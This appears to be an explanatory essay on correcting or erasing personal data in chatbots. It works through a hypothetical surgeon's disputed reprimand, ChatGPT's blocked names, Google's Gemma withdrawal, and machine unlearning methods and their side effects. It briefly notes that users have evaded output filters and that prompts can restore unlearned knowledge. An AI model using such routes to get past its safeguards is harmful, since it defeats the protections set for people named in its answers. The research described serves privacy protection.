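Columbia Journalism Review looked at almost two million notes in 2025 and found that the vast majority had never appeared under a post. Many were still rated "Needs More Ratings" because raters with opposing views had not agreed, which can cause long delays. The problem is worst on divisive subjects, where readers often most need a correction.

Part of the delay comes from the calculation itself. To avoid publishing a note on the strength of a few early ratings, the software pulls the note term towards zero until more arrive. In a simplified version, suppose that *k* people have rated a note, and that their ratings are on average *e* higher than the other terms predict. The estimated note term is then:

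iₙ = e × k / (k + λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. If *e* is 0.5 and λ is 5, a value chosen for illustration, the note term is only 0.25 after five ratings. It doesn't reach 0.40 until the twentieth rating, even if all the raters like the note equally.

*Needs More Ratings* measured how many notes are waiting for this reason. Of 529,847 withheld notes that had passed all the main checks except the 0.40 threshold, 178,783 (33.7%) would pass if more people rated them the same way. The paper proposes publishing some of these earlier by comparing them with notes X has already published. A correction to the year of Dr Keller's reprimand might need this help because, although the year isn't divisive, few people would see the post and fewer would rate the note.

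Both sides can also agree on something false. If both wrongly believed that the year was 2014, they would approve a wrong note, although *Community Notes* cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some fields. X also gives each person only one viewpoint score, so if most arguments on the site are about party politics, the model may not capture a split between surgeons and patients. *Two Fault Lines* tests a version with two scores. A note with a term below −0.05 counts as "not helpful", which can damage the standing of people who rated it helpful, so raters have some reason to guess the verdict instead of checking the board's decision.

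X lets outsiders check its results by publishing its code and ratings, which *Request a Note* (2025) used to reproduce 99.7% of the verdicts in its sample. Meta and TikTok publish no comparable data about their own programmes, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025).

### The disputed year under all four methods

The outcome depends on the available evidence. In one version of the dispute, the board's decision is available and dated 2014. In the other, nobody can find it, and two equally reliable newspapers give different years.

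| Method | The decision says 2014 | Two newspapers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal burden of proof | The patients' group has no claim, so 2012 may stay | 2012 stays, because it is not obviously wrong |
| Wikipedia | 2014, if a reliable newspaper also reports it | Both years, each with its source |
| Wikidata | 2014 as preferred, with 2012 deprecated | Both years at normal rank |
| Community Notes | A note giving 2014, if enough people rate it | Probably no note |

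The legal result in the first case is hard to defend. The group can prove the mistake but has no right to rectification. That right belongs to Dr Keller, who benefits from the mistake. The developer still has a general duty under the GDPR to keep personal data accurate, but the group can't enforce it. If the chatbot instead said 2014 and the decision said 2012, Dr Keller could send in a copy of the decision and expect a correction.

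A search engine doesn't have to delist an otherwise accurate article over a minor mistake, and a wrong year will often be minor. The year would matter much more if it determined whether the official register still showed the reprimand.

A chatbot's developer should obtain the board's decision itself, no matter who reported the error. Asking the board takes very little effort, and correcting a year doesn't suppress an article as delisting does. If the decision gives the year as 2014, the chatbot should too, and the developer should record 2012 as a rejected value, with the reason, as Wikidata would.

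A document can settle the year, so ratings are the wrong way to choose it. Ratings could be more useful for wording. No document can show whether it is fair to add "with no complaints since" after the reprimand, but if surgeons and patients both thought it was fair, that would be good evidence that it is.

If the decision never turns up, the chatbot should say that the sources disagree and give both years. If it leaves the date out, patients might assume that the reprimand was recent. A short answer can say that the reprimand happened more than ten years ago, which is true whichever year is correct.

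## Choosing which users the change should reach

Suppose the official register no longer shows the reprimand and the developer has granted Dr Keller's request. The developer still has to decide whose answers will change. Her patients will keep reading the old answer if the change reaches too few people, but people with no connection to her will lose information they wanted if it reaches too many.

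| Reach of the change | What Dr Keller gains | What other users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account | She no longer sees the reprimand, though her patients do | Nothing |
| Questions that use her name | Patients who look her up no longer read about it | Patients lose the warning, and the novelist's readers may lose answers too |
| One country or region | Most of her patients no longer read about it | Users there get less information than users elsewhere |
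| One product | That chatbot stops mentioning it, though other services built on the same model may not | Users of that product lose the information |
| All users | No service that the developer runs mentions it | People lose it even in countries whose laws would keep it public |
| Withdrawal of the whole model | The developer's services stop offering the model that mentions it | Everybody loses everything else the model could do |

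A developer can combine these limits, for example by filtering answers to questions about her in one country only. All users share the weights, so a change that reaches only some of them requires a filter or a separate version of the model.

### Delisting by name and territory

Delisting affects only searches for the person's name, and Google also limits it by place. The company removes the page from the results on all its European sites and uses location signals to block the link for people in the requester's country. If Dr Keller lived in Germany, a patient there would not find the article by searching for her name on any version of Google, but someone in Brazil still could.

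France's CNIL thought this was too little. In 2015 it ordered Google to remove delisted links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google refused, and in March 2016 the CNIL fined it 100,000 euros, according to SCL's *CJEU rules search engines do not have to carry out global de-referencing* (2019). Google challenged the fine in France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

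In *Google v CNIL*, case C-507/17, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. A search engine must remove the link from its versions for all the member states and discourage people inside the EU from reaching it through other versions. According to IPPT's summary, *Google is not required to carry out worldwide de-referencing* (2019), the Court accepted that a link visible outside the EU could affect a person inside it. But it reasoned that many countries do not recognise a right to delisting, that those that do may balance privacy against freedom of information differently, and that EU lawmakers had not chosen to extend the right beyond the member states.

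European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) warns that the judgment rules out worldwide removal only "at first glance". EU law does not require worldwide removal, but it does not forbid it either. The Court left national authorities free to order it after weighing the person's right to privacy and data protection against the right to freedom of information under national standards.

The Court's reasoning fits the reprimand better than an invented crime. Countries can reasonably disagree about how long patients should be able to read about a surgeon's old reprimand. But ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons has no value to readers in any country. A developer that corrects such a claim should correct it for all users, whether or not EU law requires that.

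### Why names are harder to sort in a chatbot

A search engine can check whether a short query contains a name, but a chatbot, as Zhang and colleagues point out, holds a conversation over many turns. A patient might ask who performs hip replacements at a certain hospital and then ask, "Has she ever been in trouble?" Neither question contains Dr Keller's name, but the answer to the second could reveal the reprimand.

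In 2024, ChatGPT would not output the name of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs, quotes him as saying that the chatbot failed on any question "for which my name is the answer". To catch cases where a name appears only in the answer, a filter has to check answers as well as questions. Even then, it may miss an answer that refers to Dr Keller only as "the surgeon".

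A filter that looks only for her name may also block too much. If a user pastes in a list of twenty doctors and asks for it in alphabetical order, the filter could block the whole list.

Delisting mostly avoids this because Google removes a particular page from the results for a name. Its reviewers can read the page to see which Anna Keller it is about, and the novelist's pages stay in the results. A chatbot answering from its weights has no page to attach the rule to, so the filter must determine from the conversation which person the user means and whether the answer mentions the reprimand.

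### The names ChatGPT refused to produce

In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Asking the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result. Users soon found that ChatGPT also would not produce the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

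Some of these people had complained about false or unwanted information. Hood, an Australian mayor, had worked at Note Printing Australia, a company involved in a bribery case. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had included him among those found guilty. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and had never been charged with a crime. He threatened to sue OpenAI. About a month later, a Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name, according to the site's article *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted advice on using the right to be forgotten to remove personal data from ChatGPT.

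ChatGPT had invented an allegation that Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, sexually harassed someone on a trip to Alaska with students, and attributed it to a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Turley had objected publicly but had not sued. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that OpenAI had dealt with the mistake by "erasing the individuals in question" instead of the error. He said the company had never contacted him. He asked whether people need a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten, though he acknowledged that no American precedent establishes one.

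Zittrain had not asked for a block and did not know why there was one. In a *New York Times* report republished by Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company added that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology ethics at Oxford, suggested in the same report that OpenAI might have blocked some prompts because false answers about people carry legal risks.

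The legal worry was reasonable, and a complete block reliably stops a chatbot from repeating an accusation. But it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anything else about Turley, including his books and his testimony to Congress. Techdirt considered the blocks a cheap way for OpenAI to avoid nuisance legal threats, and argued that users should instead be responsible for publishing claims they had not checked. Holding users responsible would help if a newspaper copied the story about Turley, but not if a reader believed it without publishing it.

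Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer had prompted the block. Some users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Others thought of a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. The historian had spent years dealing with cancelled travel plans, frozen payments and blocked letters because a Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias. The filter blocked the name whichever of the three men was meant. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and was also refused.

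The secrecy also drew attention to the people it may have been meant to protect. Users shared lists of the blocked names and speculated about what each person was hiding. Cuthbertson (2024) reports in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that some compared this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide information makes more people look for it.

However, the blocks were too narrow in one respect. Willison (2024) notes in *3rd December 2024* that they applied only to the consumer ChatGPT apps and not to OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies build products on its models. Those products could still discuss Turley and repeat the false accusation. In 2023 *The Washington Post* had already found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the claim about him.

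OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days. Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT then said the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant. The other names still produced errors, and MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, got the same refusal when it asked about Turley the following April.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now describes a narrower remedy, in which people can ask the company to stop "certain personal information" from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. They have to send links to the relevant chats and identify the information, which gives OpenAI a better basis for removing one claim without blocking a name. The help page sets no territorial limit, but the removal covers only ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI tells people to contact websites and search engines separately.

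### The withdrawal of Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted Google to go much further. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, she said Gemma had falsely described the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as accused of child rape and had claimed that she defended him. Gemma is a family of Google models that developers can download and run themselves. Google's representative, Markham Erickson, replied that hallucinations were a known problem and the company was working hard to reduce them.

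In a letter to Google's chief executive the next day, Blackburn (2025) described a second false answer. When asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, Gemma produced a claim that a state trooper had made such allegations during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, along with links to invented news articles. Her campaign was in 1998, and no such accusation existed. She saw the answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, asked how Google would remove the claim from Gemma, and told the company to "shut it down until you can control it".

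On 31 October Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. VentureBeat quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that the company had never intended the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

Blackburn considered this useless. In her follow-up letter, quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she pointed out that developers had already copied the weights into hundreds of applications, and that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took Gemini's response as proof that Google knew how to prevent the error and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. She now asked Google to shut down its AI models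 completely.

In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2025) agreed that the accusation against Blackburn was false and that she had every reason to be angry. But he reported that only the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, had produced it. That model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, which undermines her charge of political bias. Her figure of 200 million downloads covered every version and size of Gemma. Castro argued that developers choose small models because they run quickly on cheap hardware and suit uses, such as customer service, that need no knowledge of politics. He called a complete shutdown an extreme overreaction.

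Castro doesn't say how many times he asked each model, so a larger one might still make the claim occasionally. If he is right, Google's remedy was poorly targeted. Google removed the larger models from AI Studio although they had not made the accusation, and left the faulty one running wherever developers had installed it. Blackburn was right about those copies, but her remedy of shutting down Google's services would not have deleted them either. It would also have cut off Gemini's users, even though Gemini had not made the claim.

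Google could have withdrawn only the one-billion-parameter model and offered developers a corrected replacement. It does not seem to have kept the whole Gemma family out of AI Studio. *Accidental change?*, a later thread on Google's developer forum, includes a support reply about newer Gemma 4 models in AI Studio.

### Separate versions and notices of dispute

Personal versions can settle disagreements over tone, but not over a false claim about another person. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody would read the story and believe it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. A corrected version for users who ask for one would do little to prevent that. If a tenth of users chose it, the rest would still get the murder story, and those who chose it would mostly be people who already knew the story was false.

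Showing both accounts to everyone avoids this problem, because every reader learns that there is a dispute. This works for the year of the reprimand if the sources disagree, but not for Holmen's case. Saying that accounts differ on whether he murdered his sons would present a made-up claim as one side of a debate. When a claim has no source, the chatbot should stop making it.

A notice of dispute is most useful while the developer is investigating. It leaves the information available, takes little time to add and is easy to remove. Search engines already have to add such a warning once they know of legal proceedings over a page's accuracy. But if a complaint alone triggered a notice, anybody could cast doubt on a true statement. Dr Keller could have the reprimand marked as disputed without offering any evidence. A developer should therefore ask for some evidence first, such as a letter from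 the medical board or a conflicting newspaper report.

Notices don't help with a request for erasure. If the chatbot told patients that Dr Keller had asked it not to mention a reprimand, the notice itself would reveal the reprimand.

### The surgeon and the novelist

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions a month containing the name "Anna Keller", 900 about the novelist and 100 about the surgeon. A block like the one on David Mayer would prevent answers to all 1,000 to hide the surgeon's reprimand. A filter that recognises the surgeon from details such as her hospital or speciality, and removes only the reprimand, would alter at most 100 answers.

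It would sometimes mistake one woman for the other. If it mistook the novelist for the surgeon in 1% of the questions about the novelist, it would check nine answers a month for a reprimand that shouldn't be there, and her readers would normally lose nothing. Mistaking the surgeon for the novelist matters more, because some patients would still read about the reprimand.

When a question doesn't show which person the user means, the chatbot can ask whether it is the surgeon or the novelist, as ChatGPT did with David Mayer after OpenAI lifted the block. It should identify the surgeon by her speciality, because asking whether the user means "the surgeon who was reprimanded" would itself disclose the reprimand.

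If Dr Keller practises in Germany, the filter should cover the whole EU, because her rights apply throughout it and patients can easily cross a border for an operation. Few people in Canada are likely to choose a surgeon in Germany, so extending the filter to Canada would help her little. If she later moved to Canada to practise, she could make a new request, and the developer would have to consider how long Canadian authorities think patients need to know about a reprimand.

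Within the EU, the developer should apply the filter to all its own products, since a patient may use its phone app one day and its search assistant the next. It should also offer the filter to companies that build on its API. Otherwise patients could still learn about the reprimand from a doctor-comparison website that uses the same model.

The other possible changes need no territorial limit. If the reprimand stays in the answers, the corrected year should reach all users, because a wrong year is equally unhelpful in every country. If the chatbot attributes the reprimand to the novelist, the developer should correct the error in every product and country, including for readers who have never heard of the surgeon.

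## Making the change and checking other people's answers

A developer that has agreed to stop linking the reprimand to Dr Keller can filter the chatbot's answers, change the documents it looks up, edit a few of the model's weights, train the model to forget, or retrain it without the data. The first two are quick and easy to reverse, but they leave the reprimand in the weights. The other three alter the shared weights, so the developer has to check whether answers about other people have changed.

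### Filtering the answers

To build a filter, the developer writes a rule or trains a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to recognise answers that connect the surgeon with the reprimand. If a draft answer makes that connection, the system removes the sentence or has the model write another draft. Checking each answer takes a little extra computing.

The filter needs a record of what to block. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that an operator may therefore have to keep the information it is trying to withhold. A filter also works only in the service that runs it, so anyone who downloads an open model's weights gets them without the filter. Grasshoff and colleagues note that people have found ways around such filters, and doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure for erasure.

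Deciding how much to block is also hard. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that with any method that suppresses answers, a narrow block lets paraphrases through, while a broad one removes answers that other evidence supports. Suppose users ask whether Anna Keller has ever been criticised. A model that had never seen the reprimand might say yes 30% of the time, because reviewers disliked one of the novelist's books. If the developer holds that answer down to 5%, its model will differ by at least 25 percentage points from the one the developer was trying to imitate.

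Cong and colleagues propose a finer adjustment called EASE, which changes the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. One small assistant model estimates how much of a score comes from the unwanted material and its surroundings, which the system subtracts. A second estimates how much comes from similar material that should stay, which the system adds back. On questions where evidence from the two kinds of material overlaps, EASE leaked 22.2% less than an earlier method of the same type, so most of that method's leakage remained.

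### Changing the sources

If the chatbot gets the reprimand from documents it retrieves, the developer can repeat the test questions from its investigation, note which documents the system fetches, and remove or correct them. The developer can't edit a newspaper's website, but it can stop the chatbot from fetching the article for questions about Dr Keller, much as Google delists a page.

The developer then has to find the copies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches, long-term memories and summaries among the places where deleted information can survive. If the chatbot summarised the article and stored the summary, deleting the article won't delete the summary.

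The best way to correct the year is for the developer to add the board's decision to the documents that the chatbot consults. This changes only the answers that draw on the decision, and the correction lasts until somebody rebuilds the index from the old pages. But the weights may still favour 2012, so the chatbot can give the wrong year when search is off, or occasionally even when it has retrieved the right document.

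### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing replaces one fact without retraining. A common approach treats a layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer's weights, W, turn a pattern of numbers representing a subject, k\*, into a pattern that leads to an answer. To change 2012 to 2014, the engineer first works out which output pattern, v\*, would produce "2014". The engineer then looks for a small change to the weights, Δ, that minimises:

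‖(W + Δ)k\* − v\*‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first term is small when the layer gives the new answer. The second adds up how much the outputs change for other facts, kⱼ, which the engineer samples from ordinary text. λ sets the weight of the second term.

Side effects come from overlap between the patterns. Without the second term, the smallest edit that moves the output for k\* by an amount r also moves the output for another pattern k by:

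r × (k · k\*) / (k\* · k\*)

If the two patterns have the same length and a similarity of 0.2, the other output moves a fifth as far, which may or may not be enough to change an answer. The second term steers the edit away from the sampled facts, but it guarantees nothing about facts outside the sample. If the model represents the surgeon and the novelist in almost the same way, no edit to this layer can change the output for one without changing the output for the other.

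Early editing methods also had the opposite problem of changing too little. If an edit changes the date of the reprimand to 2014, the answer to "How old was Dr Keller when the board reprimanded her?" has to change too. RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark of about 5,000 edits, showed that the leading methods of the time often failed to carry a new fact through to such related answers. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Later work has improved on both problems. AlphaEdit (2024) confines the edit to directions that leave the sampled facts almost unchanged. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a way to search for the chains of other facts from which a model could reconstruct a deleted one, and to weaken those chains as well.

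Training a model on replacement facts is a cruder alternative that still damages its unrelated knowledge. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares how much of this damage different methods do for the same amount of forgetting. Training on invented replacements did several times more damage than the other methods, and the model began to invent facts in answer to unrelated questions. A developer should therefore not try to hide the reprimand by teaching the model a false career history for Dr Keller.

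### Training the model to forget

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and trains it further, so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data. The developer needs examples of what to forget. Asking Dr Keller to write them would mean collecting more sensitive material about her, and a dishonest requester could include somebody else's data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, avoid this with a system called MAGE, which needs only a name or a short description. It works as follows:

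1. The system asks the model about the person many times and keeps the details that recur.
2. It asks about those details in turn, and builds a map of what the model associates with the person.
3. From the map it writes questions whose answers the model should forget, and others about related people whose answers should stay.
4. An unlearning method trains the model on both sets.

Most methods in the last step minimise a sum of this form, as Xu and colleagues set out:

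λ₁ × (forgetting loss) + λ₂ × (retention loss) + γ × (distance from the old weights)

The simplest forgetting loss, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the unwanted answer less likely. It has no built-in stopping point, so it can wreck the model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which pushes less hard as the answer becomes less likely. The retention loss rewards the model for still answering other questions properly, or for staying close to its old answers.

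Li and colleagues tested several methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. The scores below come from training on MAGE's examples, and a higher score means the model retains more knowledge.

| Method | People to forget | Related knowledge | TriviaQA (general trivia) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
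| Gradient ascent, with training on retained data | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to old answers | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

NPO made the model forget the most, but it also lowered the model's score on related knowledge by 41% and on general trivia by 59%. Li and colleagues conclude that MAGE preserves the model's overall usefulness. The MMLU scores fit that conclusion, but the TriviaQA scores are hard to reconcile with it. A developer that checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage, possibly because MMLU is multiple choice and a model can recognise an answer that it can no longer produce unaided.

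The forgetting was also uneven. After NPO, the score on direct questions about the targets fell from 0.67 to 0.20, but on fill-in-the-blank questions it was still 0.42. The choice of examples mattered a lot too. When the researchers used examples from a simpler method of questioning the model, NPO left the overall score for the targets at 0.68, so the model had forgotten nothing.

### Where the side effects fall

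Side effects tend to cluster, so the developer doesn't need an enormous test to find them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that answers changed most for retained examples that the model represents similarly to the deleted ones. The obvious answers to check are those about the novelist and about other surgeons the board has disciplined.

But people or things that seem unrelated to a request may still be similar, in the model, to its subject. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that damage can spread to them through shared representations. For this reason *PreUnlearn* (2026) measures three layers separately: the material to be forgotten, held-out material on close topics, and material on distant ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* shows one way to choose the close material. It samples 30 facts for each deletion, all within three links of the deleted fact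 in a database of related facts.

### Deleted material that returns

Developers keep training their models after release, and later training can undo approximate unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests this on Llama 2 using TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. After the model had unlearned some of them, the researchers trained it on the deleted material again. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" recovered the material quickly. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, though not as well as a model retrained without the data.

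A developer is unlikely to retrain a model on deleted material deliberately, but might do so by accident. The deleted answers may also return without such retraining. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on data that contained none of the forgotten answers brought them back. This suggests that the training used to remove the answers had hidden them but left much of the knowledge in place.

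Newer methods slow the return of unlearned knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) took Qwen3-8B and two smaller models that had unlearned hazardous biology, and trained them for 100 steps on 100 examples from the same field. In the comparison the paper highlights, a model treated with the paper's method then scored 58.4% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 64.5% for one treated with gradient ascent. The improvement is modest, and the model treated with the new method clearly still knew some of the subject, since guessing would score 25%.

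### Retraining in whole or in part

Exact unlearning sets a much stricter standard. Let D be the training data, F the part to delete, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = P[A(D without F) ∈ S]

The definition uses probabilities because two training runs on the same data produce different weights. The unlearned model must be exactly as likely to turn out any given way as a model trained without F from the start. No list of test questions can establish this, so the guarantee has to come from the unlearning procedure.

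Training a new model from scratch without the documents in F meets the definition, and the result is permanent unless someone puts them back. This is often too expensive for a large model, but handling many requests in one run spreads the cost.

Sharding makes partial retraining possible. In a scheme called SISA, the developer splits the data into shards, trains one component on each and combines their outputs. To delete data, the developer retrains only the components trained on that data. With 20 shards, removing one document means redoing about a twentieth of the training. But if ten articles mention Dr Keller and the developer has placed them at random, they will fall in about eight shards on average (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)), so removing them all means redoing about 40% of the training. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can't apply such a scheme to a model it has already trained in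 the ordinary way.

Another approach is to replay the training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) saved copies of a model during further training and logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete an example, the system returns to the last copy saved before the model saw it and repeats every later step without it. When a random 5% of the training data for Pythia 2.8B was deleted, all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the replayed model matched those of a reference run that gave the deleted examples no weight. The method also worked for Llama 3.2 1B when 400 of 4,000 examples were removed.

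Replay is exact but can take a lot of computation. If nine articles about Dr Keller are scattered at random through the training, the first appears on average a tenth of the way in, and the system has to repeat the remaining 90%.

Sharding and replay have proven guarantees, as full retraining does. This weakens an argument that Grasshoff and colleagues report from some scholars, that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method with such a guarantee. The argument still has some force against a developer that did not prepare for sharding or replay before training started, since both methods require it.

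### When one deletion exposes somebody else

Even perfect retraining can harm people who made no request. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how well an attacker could tell whether a particular picture had been in a model's training data. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small labelled pictures, and trained 200,000 models to make the measurement precise. With the attack set to raise one false alarm in 10,000, it identified 1.5% of the training pictures. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed. It identified only 0.1% of the other 45,000.

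The researchers then removed the 5,000 exposed pictures, leaving 45,000, and trained new models. If nothing else had changed, the attack should still have identified 0.1% of the remaining pictures, but it identified 0.6%. People whose pictures remained would have become about six times as exposed because others had left.

Chance, the smaller dataset, duplicates and freed-up memory in the model did not explain the result. The most likely explanation is that an unusual picture stands out more once the pictures most like it are removed. For one picture, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing 5,000 pictures at random had almost no effect, so a single ordinary request would probably affect only people whose data closely resemble the requester's.

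The same thing can happen in language models. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted. They gave it 25,000 prompts, removed from the data every address it produced, and repeated the fine-tuning. The new model no longer produced those addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. The same prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds. In this experiment, removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five control models retrained with nothing removed revealed fewer addresses, so random variation in training does not explain the effect.

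An example shows why no method that imitates retraining can rule this out. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that publishes a median. Suppose five people earn 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 thousand euros, and the service publishes 60. The person earning 70 then has their entry deleted. The service recalculates correctly and, taking the lower of the two middle values, publishes 50, which is somebody else's salary. The paper proposes a different standard, under which deletions must reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original output and the deleted entries already revealed.

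After removing Dr Keller's data, the developer should repeat its memorisation tests for other people too. It should also withdraw the old version promptly, because leaving it available would put Dr Keller at risk. Grasshoff and colleagues describe attacks that recover deleted data by comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning.

### Whether removal is the right goal

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model often fails to meet the goals of law and policy. People use "unlearning" for two different aims, removing the influence of certain training data and suppressing certain outputs, and achieving one does not achieve the other. Filtering outputs leaves the data's influence in the weights. A model retrained without a phone number can still generate that number because it has learned the format of phone numbers. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only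 on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs of him.

Deciding which documents to delete is also difficult. If the developer removes the newspaper's article but misses a blog that repeats it, the new model can learn about the reprimand from the blog. If it removes every document that mentions the medical board, patients lose far more information than the ruling was meant to remove. Bogen and colleagues therefore want judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, rather than expect perfect results.

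Deleted knowledge can also return through the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has perfectly forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, stripes and size. A user who describes a tiger as a big, striped cat can get the model to reason about tigers again. The researchers conclude that even exact unlearning can't control what a model does, and that developers will need filters too. They are writing about dangerous knowledge and explicitly exclude privacy. A patient who pastes an article about the reprimand into the chatbot already knows about it, so this does Dr Keller little harm. Web search is more serious, because it can put the same article into the prompt of a patient who had never heard of the reprimand.

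Defenders of unlearning accept many of these points but draw a different conclusion. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) treat the shortcomings as open technical and legal questions that researchers and policymakers can resolve, and say unlearning can be used to help comply with the EU's AI Act. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls the field crucial for privacy and data protection but acknowledges that people could misuse it to delete facts.

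A second reply is that critics fault unlearning for not doing something it was never meant to do. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", would reserve it for deleting specified training data, with success judged against a model retrained without that data. It says other kinds of forgetting may be valuable but need different names and guarantees. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but calls removing the influence of particular data "untraining". On this view, a model retrained without a phone number has not failed if it happens to generate that number. Bogen and colleagues come close to agreeing when they say that removal alone may satisfy someone whose only complaint is that a company used their data without consent.

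The second reply is stronger, but it doesn't help Dr Keller much. She objects to what patients read, so suppression matters most to her. The developer should immediately filter the reprimand out of answers about her and stop retrieving the article. If the weights also hold her personal data, as the EDPB's view implies they may, the developer should leave the documents out of the next training run. Approximate unlearning in the meantime could damage the novelist's answers, and its effect might not last. It makes sense only if the filter keeps failing or a regulator insists on changing the weights sooner.

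### Counting the changed answers

Whenever the weights change, the developer can measure the effect on other people by comparing the model's answers before and after. This comparison alone exaggerates the damage, because a chatbot's answers vary even when its weights stay the same. Choosing the most likely token every time reduces the variation but may not eliminate it, since the processors that run a model don't always calculate in the same way. The developer therefore also has to measure how often the unchanged model gives different answers to the same question.

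Suppose the developer prepares 500 questions about people other than Dr Keller. Two hundred concern people close to the request, such as the novelist, other Kellers and other surgeons the board has disciplined. The rest concern people chosen at random, in case the change has damaged answers about them too. The developer asks the old model each question twice and the new model once, in fresh conversations with the same settings. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote which answer then compares the other two answers with the old model's first answer and decides whether the facts differ, ignoring changes of wording.

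| Compared with the old model's first answer | Questions |
|---|---:|
| Both the repeat and the new model's answer differ | 25 |
| Only the new model's answer differs | 40 |
| Only the repeat differs | 15 |
| Neither differs | 420 |

The new model changed 65 answers (25 + 40), or 13%. The old model changed 40 (25 + 15), or 8%, with no update. The best estimate of the update's effect is the difference, 25 answers, or 5%.

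That estimate has a margin of error, because another 500 questions would have given a somewhat different result. Let *b* be the 40 questions on which only the new model differed, *c* the 15 on which only the repeat differed, and *n* the total. The 95% margin is approximately:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.96 × √(55 − 1.25) / 500 ≈ 0.029

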